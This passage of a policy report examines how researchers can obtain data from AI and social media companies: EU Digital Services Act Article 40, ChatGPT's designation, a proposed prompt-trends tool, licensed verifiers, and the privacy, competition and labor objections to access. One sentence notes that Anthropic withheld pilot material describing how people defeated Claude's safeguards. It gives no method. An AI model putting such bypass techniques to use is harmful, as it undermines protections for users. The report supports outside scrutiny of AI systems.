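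### What happened in social media

A company that gives researchers access to data voluntarily can also withdraw it, as social media platforms have done. Platforms once let researchers collect a great deal of data, but became more restrictive after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained millions of Facebook users' information through a personality quiz. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research access in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, the next year.

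The European Union responded by making access a legal duty. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see on the service, while Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request internal data to study "systemic risks," which include harm to elections, children and users' mental well-being.

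The European Commission has enforced the duty to share public data, fining X partly for obstructing researchers. According to Tech Policy Press, the decision established that a platform can't deny people access just because they don't belong to an institution. The Commission also found that charging for access, particularly when researchers have no alternative, can unlawfully restrict their work.

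Getting internal data has been much harder. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports 49 applications by May 19, all still under assessment. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a September 16 conference talk that regulators had not yet approved any. But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), written on September 4, says the research group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI-generated search summaries. These two accounts conflict, but even if AlgorithmWatch did have access, the law had produced very little in its first year.

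Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one rejected request in *If at first you don't succeed*. They and a colleague asked for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election, including reports of rule-breaking content and the company's internal moderation guidelines. They applied on October 28, 2025, the first day they could. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot to work out how the procedure should run.

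The three applicants learned in February that they had failed five of seven requirements. All three worked at Dutch universities, but they had not proved that they were researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had also not said enough about data security, commercial independence, why they needed the data, or how they would publish results without exposing users. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They don't think the standard should be low, since the data is among the most sensitive that anyone could study.

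The European Commission named ChatGPT a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, including those in Article 40, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

It is unsettled whether researchers will be able to study ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many chats don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages. Nicholas noted that a chat with an AI might also count as private communication, which Article 40 doesn't cover. The right to public data won't help much, because almost no chats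 are public. A researcher who wants to know how often ChatGPT encourages delusions may therefore have to win a legal argument before regulators consider the application.

### A public trends tool

*We Need Google Trends for AI* (Marsh, 2026) proposes something simpler, a public tool modeled on Google Trends, which shows how interest in search terms changes over time. Marsh needed such data in 2024, when working with AlgorithmWatch on how chatbots handled German state elections. The researchers could write questions and check the answers, but they didn't know whether voters asked anything similar.

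Researchers asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often prompts contained certain election terms. Microsoft eventually supplied some figures, in which election-related prompts rose from between 2,000 and 4,000 per state in August to more than 6,000 in September. The researchers still couldn't see what people were asking or adjust their request after seeing the first results.

Outside testers don't know how many people ask about the subjects they test. A trends tool could supply that number, but it would have to report actual counts, unlike Google Trends, which shows only relative popularity.

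The tool would work best for subjects that people mention by name, such as a medicine or a political party, but someone who has a delusion doesn't type "delusion." The company would probably also hide rare phrases to protect privacy. It could close the tool, as Meta closed CrowdTangle, unless a law required the company to keep it open.

### Licensed verifiers

Several US states want independent verification organizations, which are licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set standards. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws so far. California created a designation for these organizations in September 2026 but does not require developers to use one. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five organizations. Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, but only for catastrophic risks.

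Kalkar and colleagues think this focus is too narrow, because most of the harm AI does to people is far less severe than a catastrophe. They want verifiers to examine particular products in use, with access to operating logs and complaints as well as the developer's test results. Before starting, a verifier would write down its question and the evidence it needed, and a separate oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. If the company objected, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

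A verifier that still couldn't get the evidence would report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Readers would then know that someone had asked and what was missing, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from silence.

The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a short statement of what the verifier examined, what it concluded and what it could not assess. Readers of the statement would therefore have to trust the verifier's judgment, as they do with METR's redacted assessments. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that there are few qualified evaluators and that many share professional circles with the people they would evaluate.

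### Who decides

The amount of data a researcher receives matters less if the company can choose the research question or suppress the findings. The routes to access differ considerably in how much of this control they leave to the company.

| Route | Who picks the questions | Who holds the data | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company transparency reports | The company | The company | The company |
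| Data donation | Researchers | Researchers or a panel company | Usually nobody at the AI company |
| Anthropic's pilot | Researchers whom Anthropic selects | Anthropic | Anthropic can withhold some data, but not findings it dislikes |
| Queries on the Sentinel model | The regulator | Each company | The regulator |
| Article 40(4) | Approved researchers, within the law's list of risks | The company, which must give access | Nobody can veto the findings, but a regulator can refuse access |
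| Public trends tool | Anyone, within the tool's limits | The company | The company, by restricting or closing the tool |
| Independent verifiers, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | The verifier, with the oversight body's approval | The company, which must give access | The company can dispute findings but not suppress them |

Under Article 40, researchers who receive internal data must commit to making their results available free of charge (European Commission, 2025). Anthropic's contracts also protect publication, but the company doesn't have to offer anyone another study. Marsh mentions that earlier partnerships with social media companies left researchers worried about "independence by permission." A group that hopes to be invited to do another study has a reason to avoid the most awkward questions, even if nobody asks it to.

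### How strong the objections are

Privacy is the best reason to refuse access to conversations, but a much weaker reason to refuse to publish totals. During the dispute over its search data, Google said its security team had linked searches to named people in less than two hours under the Commission's draft rules. The Commission later revised the rules, and the final version restricts the data to eligible search engines bound by contracts and audits.

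Companies also use the privacy objection tactically. PPC Land reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, contacted more than 60 outside parties about the Commission's consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The privacy concerns may still be valid, but this is a reason to have someone outside the company test them, as Imperial College did for Anthropic.

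The objection that sharing data would help competitors is stronger for raw logs than for aggregate statistics. Nicholas cites Berkeley researchers who trained a capable chatbot for about $300 using 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, so raw logs are valuable to a rival. But it is hard to see how a rival could profit much from knowing what share of conversations encourage a delusion, except by advertising a lower figure of its own.

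Some results could also help people misuse a model. In its pilot, Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of each study's categories for this reason, so the risk does not justify withholding the rest. But the withheld material describes how people defeated Claude's safeguards, which some safety researchers study. They would need a confidential arrangement to see it.

Labor is a more serious obstacle than computing costs. At the prices Tamkin and colleagues reported in 2024, running Clio on 250,000 conversations would cost about $122, although a study with many questions would cost more. But Anthropic found the pilot slow and demanding, and says this will make it hard to expand. Most of the work went into revising questions, legal review and reading every description by hand, and each new study would require it again. European regulators have a similar problem with applications under Article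 40, most of which end up with the Irish authority. Standard questions that every developer answered each quarter would take much less work per answer than custom studies, because reviewers could approve the wording once and reuse it.
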